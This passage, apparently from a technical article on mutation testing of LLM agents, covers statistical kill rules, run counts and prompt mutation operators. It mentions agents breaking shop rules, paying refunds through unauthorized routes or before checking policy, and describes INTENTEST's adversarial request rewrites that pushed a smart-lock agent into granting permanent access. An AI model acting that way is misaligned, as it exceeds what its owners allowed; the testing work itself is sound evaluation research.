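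The published tables give each model one safety score per benchmark, with no separate scores for runs with faults or rewording, so they don't show whether agents break more rules when their tools fail. A tester would need to know this about the back-door payment.

### Problems with the ratio

Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 50 of a 100-task suite before a change and tasks 51 to 100 after it. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the ratio of the two accuracies is 1. Princeton University's *Methodology* page explains that a score of 1 means "the perturbation caused no degradation", but every customer request that used to succeed would now fail.

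Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements in accuracy, which can reveal a faulty test. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A supposedly equivalent rewording mentions France and asks about Paris, which removes two reasoning steps. If accuracy rose as a result, the tester could see from an uncapped ratio above 1 that the new wording had made the task easier, whereas the capped ratio would be 1, the score for perfect robustness.

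The cap also makes random variation look like harm. Suppose an unchanged agent runs the same suite twice, solving 52 tasks on one pass and 48 on the other. If the 52 comes first, the ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the 48 comes first, the ratio is 52/48, which the cap reduces to 1. The average over the two orders is 0.96. For an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the expected capped ratio between two passes is about 0.95.

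This problem is worse when there are fewer successes. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an environment ratio of 0.938. These figures are consistent with 16 successes in 78 runs before the change and 15 after it, so a single run may account for the whole loss.

Claude 3 Haiku also shows that the ratio can reveal little about an agent's quality. Its robustness score on τ-bench is 0.98, but it broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, and its safety score is 0.55. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page, GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the runs and broke rules in only 5%, for a safety score of 0.97. Its robustness score is lower, at 0.92. An agent that fails most tasks to begin with has few successes to lose, and the ratio doesn't measure how it fails.

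The ratio also suits some changes better than others. A new date format should not affect a good agent's performance, so 1 is a sensible target. In the earlier example of the missing refund tool, the best possible ratio was 54/90, or 0.6. A higher score would be a reason to check for payments made through unauthorized routes.

### Comparing results task by task

A task-by-task comparison avoids several of these problems. The tester sorts the tasks into those that the agent solved both times (kept), only before the change (lost), only after it (gained), and neither time. The uncapped ratio is then

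(kept + gained) ÷ (kept + lost)

so gains can cancel out losses. The loss rate leaves out the gains:

loss rate = lost ÷ (kept + lost)

If an agent solves 50 tasks before a mutation and a different 50 afterwards, its ratio is 1 and its loss rate is 100%. Reporting the gains separately also shows any improvement that the cap would hide.

Chance affects this comparison too. If an agent solves each of 100 tasks 80% of the time, then on a second pass under identical conditions it would, on average, fail 16 tasks it had solved the first time and solve 16 it had failed. The tester should therefore compare each task's pass rate over repeated runs, and compare two sets of runs of the unchanged agent to see how much the results can be expected to change without any mutation.

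The list of lost tasks can also show whether the loss was necessary. If the agent without a refund tool now fails only on refunds, the change forced those losses, and the traces will show whether the agent was honest about them. If it also fails to tell customers when their parcels will arrive, that loss was unnecessary, because the task never depended on the refund tool.

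## Deciding whether a change altered behaviour

An unchanged agent can reach the same refund by different routes. Suppose the customer-service agent checks the policy before asking for the email address in 70% of runs and afterwards in the other 30%. The probability that two runs follow the same route is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the tester ran each agent once and counted any difference in route as a kill, an exact copy would count as killed 42% of the time. Comparing the closing messages word for word would count almost every copy as killed. The tester therefore has to compare two sets of runs and count a kill only if they differ by more than chance would produce.

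### Kill rules from deep learning

Researchers who applied mutation testing to neural networks met this problem first, because training is partly random. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical solution in 2020, which was to compare groups of trained networks instead of single ones, according to *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025). DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool from 2021, implements this idea. By default it trains the original and the mutant 20 times each, according to *DeepMetis* (2021). It then compares the two sets of accuracy scores and counts the mutant as killed if the difference is large enough to matter and statistically significant. The difference is significant if the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the original and the mutant were really the same,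 is below 0.05.

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, tried this rule on an unmutated network. They trained 200 copies of a network that reads handwritten digits, split them into two groups, and repeatedly drew 20 from each to compare. Of these comparisons, 6% met the rule for a kill, about what a 5% threshold allows.

The results for real mutants are more worrying, because two testers with the same mutant and the same tests could easily reach opposite conclusions. The rule declared a kill in 13% of the draws when the mutation deleted about 3% of the training data, 45% when it deleted about 9%, 85% when it deleted about 19%, and 100% when it deleted about 31%. Tambon and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a kill instead of giving a yes or no, and *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026)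 does the same for each test input.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding tests can make a killed mutant survive. In their case study, DeepCrime's rule killed a mutant with 800 tests but not with 900, because extra tests can dilute the difference in average accuracy. Their alternative applies Fisher's exact test to each input separately, which gives a p-value for the difference between two success counts. If 17 of 20 original networks and 11 of 20 mutated networks get an input right, p is 0.082 and the input doesn't kill the mutant. If 18 of the originals get it right, p is 0.031 and it does. One such input is enough to kill a mutant, so adding tests can't undo a kill. But the rule doesn't correct for the number of inputs, so each new input adds another chance of a false kill.

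### AgentAssay's three kill conditions

With an agent, the randomness arises in every run, so the tester can rerun the agent instead of retraining a network. Bhardwaj defines a mutant as killed if at least one of three conditions holds on at least one scenario, meaning a task together with its evaluator:

- **Changed verdict:** The original and the mutant get different verdicts.
- **Different pass rate:** The two pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
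- **Shifted distribution:** A statistical test finds that the outputs, or features of the traces such as their length, follow a different distribution.

The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, and it depends on a Wilson interval, a range of true pass rates that are compatible with the observed one. For an observed pass rate p̂ in n runs, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

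where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a threshold θ, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 0.85 and an observed pass rate of 90%, 50 runs give an interval of 0.79 to 0.96, which is inconclusive. So is the interval from 100 runs, 0.83 to 0.94. With 200 runs the lower end reaches 0.851, and the agent passes.

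Suppose the tester deletes the instruction to check the policy before promising a refund. The original passes 45 of 50 runs and the mutant 38 of 50. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for this drop of 14 percentage points, and the verdicts for the original and the mutant are both inconclusive, so the mutant survives the first two conditions. With 200 runs each and the same pass rates, test scenario and evaluator, the p-value falls below 0.001 and the verdict changes from pass to fail, so both conditions kill the mutant.

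Bhardwaj then computes the usual mutation score, the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills, overall and for each class of operator. This score depends on the number of runs as well as the tests, so it means little unless the tester reports both.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of runs per agent needed to detect a fall in the pass rate from p₁ to p₂:

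n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, and z₂ sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a real fall. In a one-sided test for a fall, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. The table applies the formula to an original agent with a true pass rate of 0.90.

| Mutant's true pass rate | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
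| 0.85 | 746 |
| 0.80 | 215 |
| 0.75 | 106 |
| 0.70 | 65 |
| 0.50 | 19 |

A mutation that halves the pass rate can be detected in a few runs, but smaller drops take many more. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, stopping early where possible, and calls this adequate for detecting drops of 15 percentage points or more. However, when two agents are compared directly with 30 runs each, the chance of detecting a drop in pass rate from 0.90 to 0.75 is below one half.

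The paper's worked example also contains an error. For detecting a fall of 0.10 from a pass rate of 0.90, it lists about 109 runs as the result of the paper's first sample-size formula, but that formula gives 190. The figure of 109 fits a test of whether a single agent has fallen below a fixed rate of 0.90. A comparison of two agents with only 109 runs each would detect the fall about two times in three instead of nine times in ten.

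The minimum difference in the pass-rate condition can also make the test miss a real change. If the true fall and the minimum are both 10 points, the observed fall will be too small about half the time, however many runs the tester does. Bhardwaj's theorem guarantees 90% power in this situation, but the actual power can't be much above 50%. The tester should set the minimum well below the smallest fall that matters, for example at 5 points if that fall is 10.

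These figures are based on an evaluator that makes no mistakes. Suppose a model judge accepts 95% of good runs and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. True pass rates of 0.90 and 0.80 then appear as 0.865 and 0.78. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.5, and the number of runs needed rises from 215 to 342.

### How an unchanged agent gets killed

The changed-verdict condition looks like the strictest of the three, and Bhardwaj describes it as the strongest. It can also be the least reliable. Take an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90, a threshold of 0.85 and 200 runs. The Wilson interval clears the threshold only if at least 180 runs succeed, and 180 is exactly the number the agent achieves on average. It therefore passes about 56% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. Two identical copies get different verdicts with a probability of

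2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.49

so the condition kills an unchanged agent about half the time.

More runs don't help at first. With 50 runs, the agent needs 48 successes to pass, which happens only 11% of the time, and two copies disagree in about 20% of comparisons. The disagreement rate rises to 49% at 200 runs and falls to about 2% at 800, when almost every copy passes. These false kills occur because "pass" and "inconclusive" are treated as different behaviour, although "inconclusive" only means that the evidence is insufficient. Counting only changes between pass and fail would remove nearly all of them.

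Multiple tests are the other main source. A suite kills a mutant if any one scenario does, so each scenario adds to the chance of a mistake. With one uncorrected test at the 5% level on each of 10 independent scenarios, the chance of at least one false kill is up to

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

It is often lower in practice, because Fisher's test is conservative with small counts and the minimum difference excludes some chance differences. But AgentAssay's definition applies three conditions to every scenario, and each can give a wrong result.

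### Controls, paired tasks and corrections

The most direct safeguard, which Tambon and colleagues used, is to run the kill rule on two sets of runs from the original agent. Because both sets come from the same agent, any kill is false. A handful of these controls would expose a badly broken rule. If the false-kill rate is 49%, five controls have about a 97% chance of producing at least one false kill. Confirming a rate as low as 5% takes many more comparisons, though the tester can save money by repeatedly drawing both sets from one large pool of stored runs.

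Comparing the original and the mutant task by task makes better use of the runs than comparing their totals, which treats differences in task difficulty as noise. Suppose each agent attempts the same 100 tasks once, and the original solves 80 and the mutant 70. Fisher's test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.14. McNemar's test instead uses only the number of tasks the mutant lost (solved by the original alone) and the number it gained (solved by the mutant alone). If the mutation had no effect, the mutant would be as likely to gain a task as to lose one. If it lost 12 and gained 2, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be only 0.013. If it lost 22 and gained 12, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 0.12.

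The usual remedy for multiple scenarios is to require stronger evidence from each. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction when combining the verdicts of a suite, but doesn't include a correction in the definition of a kill. Since one significant scenario is enough for a kill, applying the correction amounts to dividing the threshold by the number of scenarios. With 10 scenarios, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.005 instead of 0.05. This stricter threshold requires more runs. Detecting a change from 0.90 to 0.80 with a two-sided test takes 263 runs per agent at the 5% level and 418 at the 0.5% level.

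The correction also brings back the flaw that Kim and colleagues wanted to remove. In a suite with one scenario, a p-value of 0.01 is enough to kill a mutant. If the tester adds nine scenarios that the mutation doesn't affect, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the same p-value no longer kills it.

It is better to decide in advance which scenario should reveal each mutant, because a single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For an agent that has lost its identity rule, the scenario would be a customer who refuses to give an email address.

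### Comparing traces

Two agents can have the same pass rate and still work differently, which is why AgentAssay includes the shifted-distribution condition. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a more developed way to compare traces. For each task, they calculate

distance² = (average similarity of two original runs) + (average similarity of two changed runs) − 2 × (average similarity of an original run and a changed run)

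Suppose the agent that checks the policy first in 70% of runs has a mutant that does so in only 40%. Two runs have a similarity of 1 if they follow the same route and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.58 between two original runs, 0.52 between two mutant runs, and 0.46 between an original run and a mutant run. The squared distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. For an exact copy of the original, all three averages are 0.58, so the agent's ordinary variation cancels out and the distance is zero.

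What the test can detect depends on how the tester defines similarity. Raj and colleagues use one measure for the mix of tools and another for the sequence of calls. Suppose one run looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund, while another looks up the order, issues the refund and then checks the policy. The first measure finds no difference because the mix is identical. The second compares the sequences step by step and finds that two of the three steps are out of place. That difference matters a great deal to a shop, because the second run issued the refund before checking whether it was allowed.

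The method's theory requires at least two runs of the unchanged agent on each task to measure how much its behaviour varies on its own. Raj and colleagues ran it only once per task in their experiments, so they had no direct way to tell how much of a difference came from the perturbation and how much from ordinary variation.

Bhardwaj compresses each trace into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, the length of the answer, errors, recoveries and cost. A statistical test, Hotelling's T², then compares the two agents' average fingerprints. It can detect a shift to a slower or more expensive route even if every run still passes.

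A shift in the traces has a serious defect as a kill condition, though, because it doesn't involve the evaluator. A suite of ten tasks with no checks could kill most mutants this way, because the traces would still differ. The condition is also too sensitive when there are many runs. If "Confirm identity" makes the agent's messages two words longer on average, enough runs will make that difference statistically significant.

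Comparing traces is more useful for separating the two factors in the earlier formula, b × s. A shift in the traces shows that behaviour changed, and someone can then judge whether the change matters, which gives b. The verdicts and pass rates show whether the suite's checks detected the change, which gives s.

### Mutants that seem to change nothing

Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent when no significant difference appears. This rule is circular, because the same lack of evidence that lets a mutant survive also removes it from the score. With few runs, this can greatly inflate the score. Suppose 100 mutants each reduce the true pass rate from 0.90 to 0.80, and the tester runs the original agent and each mutant 50 times on one scenario. Fisher's test will detect the drop in only about 20 mutants. If the equivalence check uses the same runs, it removes the other 80, and the suite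 scores 20/20. Using fewer runs would not lower the score, as long as at least one mutant was killed.

To support a claim of equivalence, the tester has to start by assuming that the mutant's pass rate differs from the original's by at least a chosen margin, such as 10 percentage points, and call the mutant equivalent only if the evidence rules that out. If both agents have a true pass rate of 0.90, showing equivalence with 90% power takes about 195 runs of each agent for a 10-point margin and about 780 for a 5-point margin. Mutants that meet the standard for neither a kill nor equivalence remain undecided.

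When some mutants are undecided, the score is a range. If a suite kills 12 of 20 mutants, 3 are equivalent within the margin and 5 are undecided, the score is 12/17, or 71%, if all five are real survivors, and 12/12, or 100%, if all five are equivalent. If the range is wide, the tester should do more runs before drawing conclusions about the suite.

Even strong evidence of equivalence applies only to the scenarios tested. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes "stubborn" mutants in ordinary software, which behave differently from the original only on inputs that are hard to find. For the customer-service agent, even thousands of runs on the 60-dollar kettle might not reveal the loss of the 200-dollar rule. The equivalence check should therefore use scenarios from outside the suite it is helping to score, including some written specifically to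 expose the mutation's effect.

### Cost and stopping early

The total number of runs in a mutation analysis is roughly the number of mutants times the number of scenarios times the number of runs for each mutant and scenario pair. With 12 mutants, 10 scenarios and 215 runs per pair, plus the original's runs, the total is 27,950. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so this analysis would cost about 140,000 to 420,000 dollars. At roughly 3 cents per run, the price of Bhardwaj's own much simpler trials, it would cost about 840 dollars.

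Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested 1,084 mutants with 29,601 runs, or about 27 per mutant. They ran each test three times and took a majority vote, reused the original's runs for every mutant, and gave each mutant only the tests connected to the part it changed. Reusing the original's runs is sensible, but one lucky or unlucky baseline then distorts every comparison in the same direction.

Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient can also reduce the number of runs. But repeatedly checking the p-value and stopping when it drops below 0.05 produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance of one. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five checks raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 16.5%. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), the rate reached 37.6% with 100 checks.

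Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running tally of the evidence. For example, the test can decide whether an agent's pass rate is 0.90 or 0.80, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a drop. Each success then subtracts 0.118 from the tally and each failure adds 0.693. The test accepts the agent if the tally falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the tally reaches 2.89, so an agent that starts with 20 straight successes is accepted and one that starts with five straight failures is rejected.

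Bhardwaj says this takes 52 runs on average if the agent is sound and 34 if it has got worse. The paper's own method gives about 54 in both cases, which is still half of the 109 runs for the equivalent fixed-size test. The saving depends on the agent, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes of sequential methods generally. If the true pass rate is 0.85, midway between the two hypotheses, the test takes about 78 runs and is almost equally likely to accept or reject the agent. The 78% saving in Bhardwaj's experiments came from agents that passed every run, which leads to acceptance in the fewest runs.

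This test also assumes that the original's pass rate is known. In mutation testing, that rate is itself an estimate, so a kill decision needs a sequential test that compares two agents. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, compare models in batches and use the same stricter cutoff after each batch. Their stopping rules include one for equivalence, which ends the test when the difference lies within a chosen margin. They also measured models individually on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, where stopping at a margin of error of 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost.

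Their guarantee assumes independent observations, a test statistic with a roughly normal distribution, and a number of looks fixed in advance. The normal approximation is poor for small batches from an agent that almost always passes. "Anytime-valid" tests don't need a fixed schedule because they keep the false-alarm rate below 5% no matter when the tester stops. The one in *Bayes with No Shame* had a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. These tests have lower power than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

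No stopping rule can correct for runs that aren't independent. Bhardwaj warns that some model suppliers store and reuse answers to identical requests, in which case 50 runs may contain far less information than 50 independent ones. A supplier may also update the model partway through a test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem, warns that such a change can invalidate the decision to stop, as can choosing later test items based on earlier results.

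Drift is a particular problem when the tester compares a new mutant with stored runs of the original, which Bhardwaj recommends to avoid repeating those runs. If the original ran on Monday, the supplier updated the model on Tuesday and the mutant ran on Wednesday, the tester can't tell whether the mutation or the update caused a difference in behaviour. Alternating between the two agents on the same tasks takes more runs, but it tests both on the same model at nearly the same time.

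## Changing the prompt

Bhardwaj's four prompt operators imitate ordinary edits to an agent's standing instructions: rewording them, rearranging them, adding clutter and deleting a line. The agent's owner writes these instructions, and they apply to every customer. The model also reads the customer's message, but the owner can't edit it, so a test that rewords the message measures something different.

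### Synonym substitution

Bhardwaj's example of this operator changes "Summarize the document" to "Condense the document". If the customer-service agent behaves the same with "Confirm identity" as with "Verify identity", its owner can tidy the prompt without much worry. If its behavior changes, even a small stylistic edit needs a full retest.

The operator's premise fails when the new word changes the rule, as "credit" can when it replaces "refund". Replacing "promising" with "granting" in "Check the policy before promising a refund" also changes the rule. The verbs are close in meaning, but the new wording lets the agent promise a refund before checking the policy. Using a thesaurus can lead to a worse error, because it may list "approve" as a synonym for "pass", as in passing a law. The fourth instruction would then begin "Approve any refund above 200 dollars".

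Rewording a prompt can remove words that match a tool's name. Suppose a mutation changes "Check the policy" to "Consult the guidelines" for an agent with a tool called "check policy". The new instruction means much the same to a person but shares no word with the tool's name. If the agent then stops calling the tool, the mutant is still fair, and it shows that the agent relied on matching words. The owner can remove that dependence by naming the tool in the instruction.

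A language model can easily produce such rewordings, but they still have to be tested. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a dataset of slight prompt changes, notes that models can generate variations of a prompt but can't assess which work best.

### How much of the sensitivity is real

Older studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which differences in spacing, separators and capital letters changed some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

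Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the evaluator. Some evaluators look for the answer in a fixed format and reject correct answers that are phrased differently. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without using its written answer. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 prompt versions for each. They scored the answers with these older methods where possible, and also with a judge model that decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

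On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under the older scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that scoring and half a point with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based checker could recognise equivalent expressions, the ranking of the models was about equally stable under both methods. The problem is therefore overly strict matching, which a well-written rule can avoid.

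A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators marked the models' answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 prompts. The mark was the same under every prompt for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on the hardest science benchmark. The models always picked their most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

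That 27% includes every question where at least one of the 12 prompts changed the verdict, so the effect of a single rewording is smaller. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If one prompt gives a different verdict from the other 11, 11 pairs differ, and if the prompts split six against six, 36 pairs differ. Switching from one prompt to another would therefore change the verdict on 4.5% to 15% of questions on average. If gains and losses roughly cancel out, accuracy hardly changes.

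The same problem exists for agents. An evaluator that searches the closing message for "refund issued" would reject a synonym mutant that writes "I've sent the money back", even if the refund went through correctly. A tester should rule this out before blaming the agent, most easily by checking the shop's records instead of the message.

Agents may be more sensitive to wording than Hua and colleagues' results suggest, because the benchmarks in that study consist of questions with one answer and no tools, so a misreading has no later steps to affect. Rabanser and colleagues found some loss of accuracy after rewording even on τ-bench. The evaluator there compares databases, so strict matching of the agent's words can't explain the loss, although chance may explain part of it.

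Eliav's own experiment, from July 2026, suggests that the effects depend heavily on the model. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, written as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. No model did reliably better with markdown, and one did reliably better with plain text. Eliav also moved the rules between the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and the user's message. At 160 rules, placement mattered at least as much as format for four of the five models, but the move helped two of them and hurt the other two.

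None of Bhardwaj's four operators changes format or placement. Both changes are easy to add, and they have an advantage over synonyms because they keep the wording of every rule the same.

### Instruction reordering

Reordering the instructions should reveal whether the agent neglects rules in certain positions. Bhardwaj defines the operator as a random permutation that preserves the content of the instructions while "altering priority". If a model gives earlier instructions priority over later ones, a new order can change what the prompt requires whenever two instructions conflict. Suppose the shop adds a sixth instruction, "Settle every complaint in a single reply". It conflicts with the identity check, which requires the agent to ask the customer a question. The owner should specify which rule takes precedence before anyone tests the order.

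Order also carries meaning in any prompt written as a procedure. Take this version of the refund rules:

1. Look up the order.
2. Verify the customer's identity.
3. Check the policy.
4. Issue the refund.

The four steps can be arranged in 23 other orders. In 18, the refund comes before at least one of the checks. In three of the remaining five, the agent has to verify the customer's identity before looking up the email address on the order. Only the other two mutants are harmless, so a tester who used the operator without checking the mutants and expected the agent's behavior to stay the same would count the agent as fragile for following its instructions.

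Models show position effects, but not always in the same direction. The clearest evidence comes from long lists of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), errors in IFScale were more common in the last third of the list than in the first, most noticeably with 150 to 200 instructions. The same paper also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed earlier instructions more often, while some other models favoured later ones. Moving the identity rule to the top might therefore help one model and hurt another.

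A single random order is a poor test of position because it moves several rules at once. If the agent stops checking identity, the cause could be the rule's new position or its new neighbours. *Instruction Capacity* shuffles the list many times, which separates the effect of a position from the difficulty of the rule in it. For the customer-service agent's five instructions, a design that needs fewer variants is to move the first instruction to the end repeatedly until the original order returns. The original and the four mutants then put every rule in every position once, with mostly the same neighbours.

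Many prompts also contain worked examples, and researchers applied mutation testing to these before they applied it to agents' instructions. *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024) applied six operators to prompts with 20 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. It used three small models and five text-classification datasets, with 20 mutants per operator. On average, 59% of the test questions that a model had answered correctly went wrong under at least one of 20 shuffled orders of the examples. The figure was 52% when the mutants gave one example a wrong label, and 13% when they cut one example's text in half.

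Each question had 20 chances for its answer to change, so the 59% could arise even if as few as 4% of answers changed under any one shuffle. MILE also counts each of these changes in the test's favour, although a good model's answers shouldn't depend on the order of the examples. It therefore has the same conflict as AgentAssay, because a fragile model makes its tests look stronger.

### Noise injection

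Prompts accumulate irrelevant text as people add background and forget to remove it. A noise mutant should show whether the agent can still pick out its rules.

The premise fails if the added text is relevant to the task. For example, a paragraph on the shop's history might include the sentence "Our founder promised that no customer would ever have to argue for a refund". A person would probably read this as background, but a model could reasonably take it as policy and stop checking identity. Two kinds of noise are therefore useful. A paragraph about the shop's architecture tests whether extra length distracts the agent, and a paragraph about refunds that contains no instruction tests whether the agent can tell background from rules.

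Many software projects now use a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to add standing instructions to a coding agent's prompt, often with an overview of the project's folders. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps agents took before they first opened a file that the task required them to change. The instruction files didn't meaningfully shorten this search. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer with them because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, even though the text was already in its prompt. A check of only the finished code would not detect these extra steps.

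### Instruction dropout

A dropout mutant that survives usually points to a missing test, but it can also mean that the deleted instruction did nothing.

τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced, looks like a natural place to try this operator. Each agent's system prompt contains the shop's or airline's policy word for word, and according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an agent that breaks any rule scores zero on the task. The evaluator can't enforce that fully, however, because it compares databases and so detects a broken rule only if the final records are different. If the customer-service agent lost its identity rule and refunded an honest customer without asking any questions, the records would be perfect.

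Studies of AGENTS.md files show how common this kind of survivor can be. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. They ran each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. Deleting the developers' file lowered the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Deleting the generated file raised it by about 2%, which was also not significant. Deleting either file reduced the number of steps the agents took, and the generated files had increased costs by 23%.

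Deleting the file left the agents' scores about the same, but the traces show that it changed how they worked. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention a tool are also more likely to need it, which exaggerates the contrast. But on the same tasks, agents ran more tests and used more project-specific tools when the file was present.

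Whether this is a flaw in the tests depends on what the project's owners want. If they need every contributor to use `uv`, the suite has a gap, because no test fails when an agent uses something else. If they only care whether the code works, the suite is fine and the instruction may not be worth keeping.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with two newer agents on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 25 of 45 runs with the context file in its prompt and 24 of 45 without it. Codex passed 29 of 51 with it and 30 of 51 without. Khatri also examined the runs that came closest to passing. In one, the agent built the required compiler optimisation but with a logic error. In another, the agent chose the wrong design for renewing a login. In both cases the agent had the information it needed about the project, so no line in the file could have prevented the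 failure.

One deletion did seem to matter. The file for one project warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run with the warning and 3.7 times without it, and the average run grew from 34 minutes to 45. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri looked for the explanation after seeing the data.

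Khatri's experiment also shows how a dropout test can fail for lack of suitable tasks. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed every run, and deleting an instruction can't lower a pass rate of zero. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not for the other, so a tester who picks tasks of medium difficulty for one model may need different tasks for another. The sample was also small. In Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

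### When deleting an instruction helps

In a long prompt, instructions compete with one another. In Eliav's experiment, no model produced a single response that obeyed every rule once there were 80 or more rules, whatever the format or placement. That sounds like a collapse, but it is partly arithmetic. If a model has an independent 95% chance of obeying each rule, it will obey all of them in

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

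of responses with five rules, and in

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

of responses with 80. A perfect-response rate near zero is compatible with a model that follows most of its rules most of the time.

Compliance with each rule can also fall as the list grows. In IFScale, the best model followed 68% of 500 instructions. That figure is now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post from Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, reran the benchmark and found that improvement. Real agents' prompts usually contain far fewer than 500 rules, but they can still be long. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

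This complicates the interpretation of a dropout mutant. Suppose a prompt has 100 rules and the agent obeys each of them 90% of the time. The tester deletes one. Compliance with that rule falls to zero, but the shorter list lifts the others to 91%. Average compliance with the original 100 rules is then

(99 × 0.91 + 0) ÷ 100 = 0.901

which is slightly higher than before. A suite that reports only the average would miss the deletion, or even record it as an improvement. The remedy is to score the deleted rule separately from the others.

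This effect is probably too small to notice in a prompt with five instructions. If a mutant of that prompt does better than the original, the more likely explanation is that the deleted instruction was doing harm. For instance, an instruction to "always check the policy" might make the agent look up the refund policy before telling a customer when a parcel will arrive. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the extra requirements in AGENTS.md files similarly make tasks harder, because two models used more reasoning tokens when a file was present. They recommend including only what an agent can't already find in the project's other documentation.

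### Rewriting the user's request

Rewording the customer's message is a metamorphic test, not a mutation of the agent, and a failure calls for a different remedy. If the agent works when its prompt says "Verify identity" but fails when it says "Confirm identity", the owner can keep the first wording. The owner can't control whether customers write "cracked" or "broken", so the agent has to handle both.

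The two kinds of text aren't always clearly separate. Codex has no separate setting for a system prompt, so Khatri put the project's instructions at the start of the user's message. The same rules may have a different effect there, as Eliav's results on placement show.

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared under the title *TAI3*, has the most developed method for rewriting requests. The method starts from the documentation of the agent's tools. For each input a tool needs, a model lists the kinds of value a user might give, sorted into valid values, invalid values and missing information. Each kind of value becomes one cell in a table, and the model writes a plain request for each cell. The examples below, from a smart lock controlled by an agent running GPT-4o mini, show what can go wrong in each category.

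| Category | Request | Right response | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Let Tom in for one hour from 10:00 tomorrow | Grant that hour | Entered 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist |
| Invalid | Let a guest in every week, which the tool can't do | Refuse or warn the user | Granted permanent access |
| Missing information | Let a guest in "tomorrow" | Ask for the times | Granted access for the whole day |

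A second stage rewrites each plain request to make an error more likely without changing what the user wants. A model proposes several rewrites and discards any that seem to change the intent. A small model then estimates how easily it could recover the intended action from each remaining rewrite, and the system sends the hardest ones to the agent. When a rewrite causes an error, the system stores a one-sentence description of the trick, such as using a relative date instead of an exact one, and reuses the trick on similar inputs.

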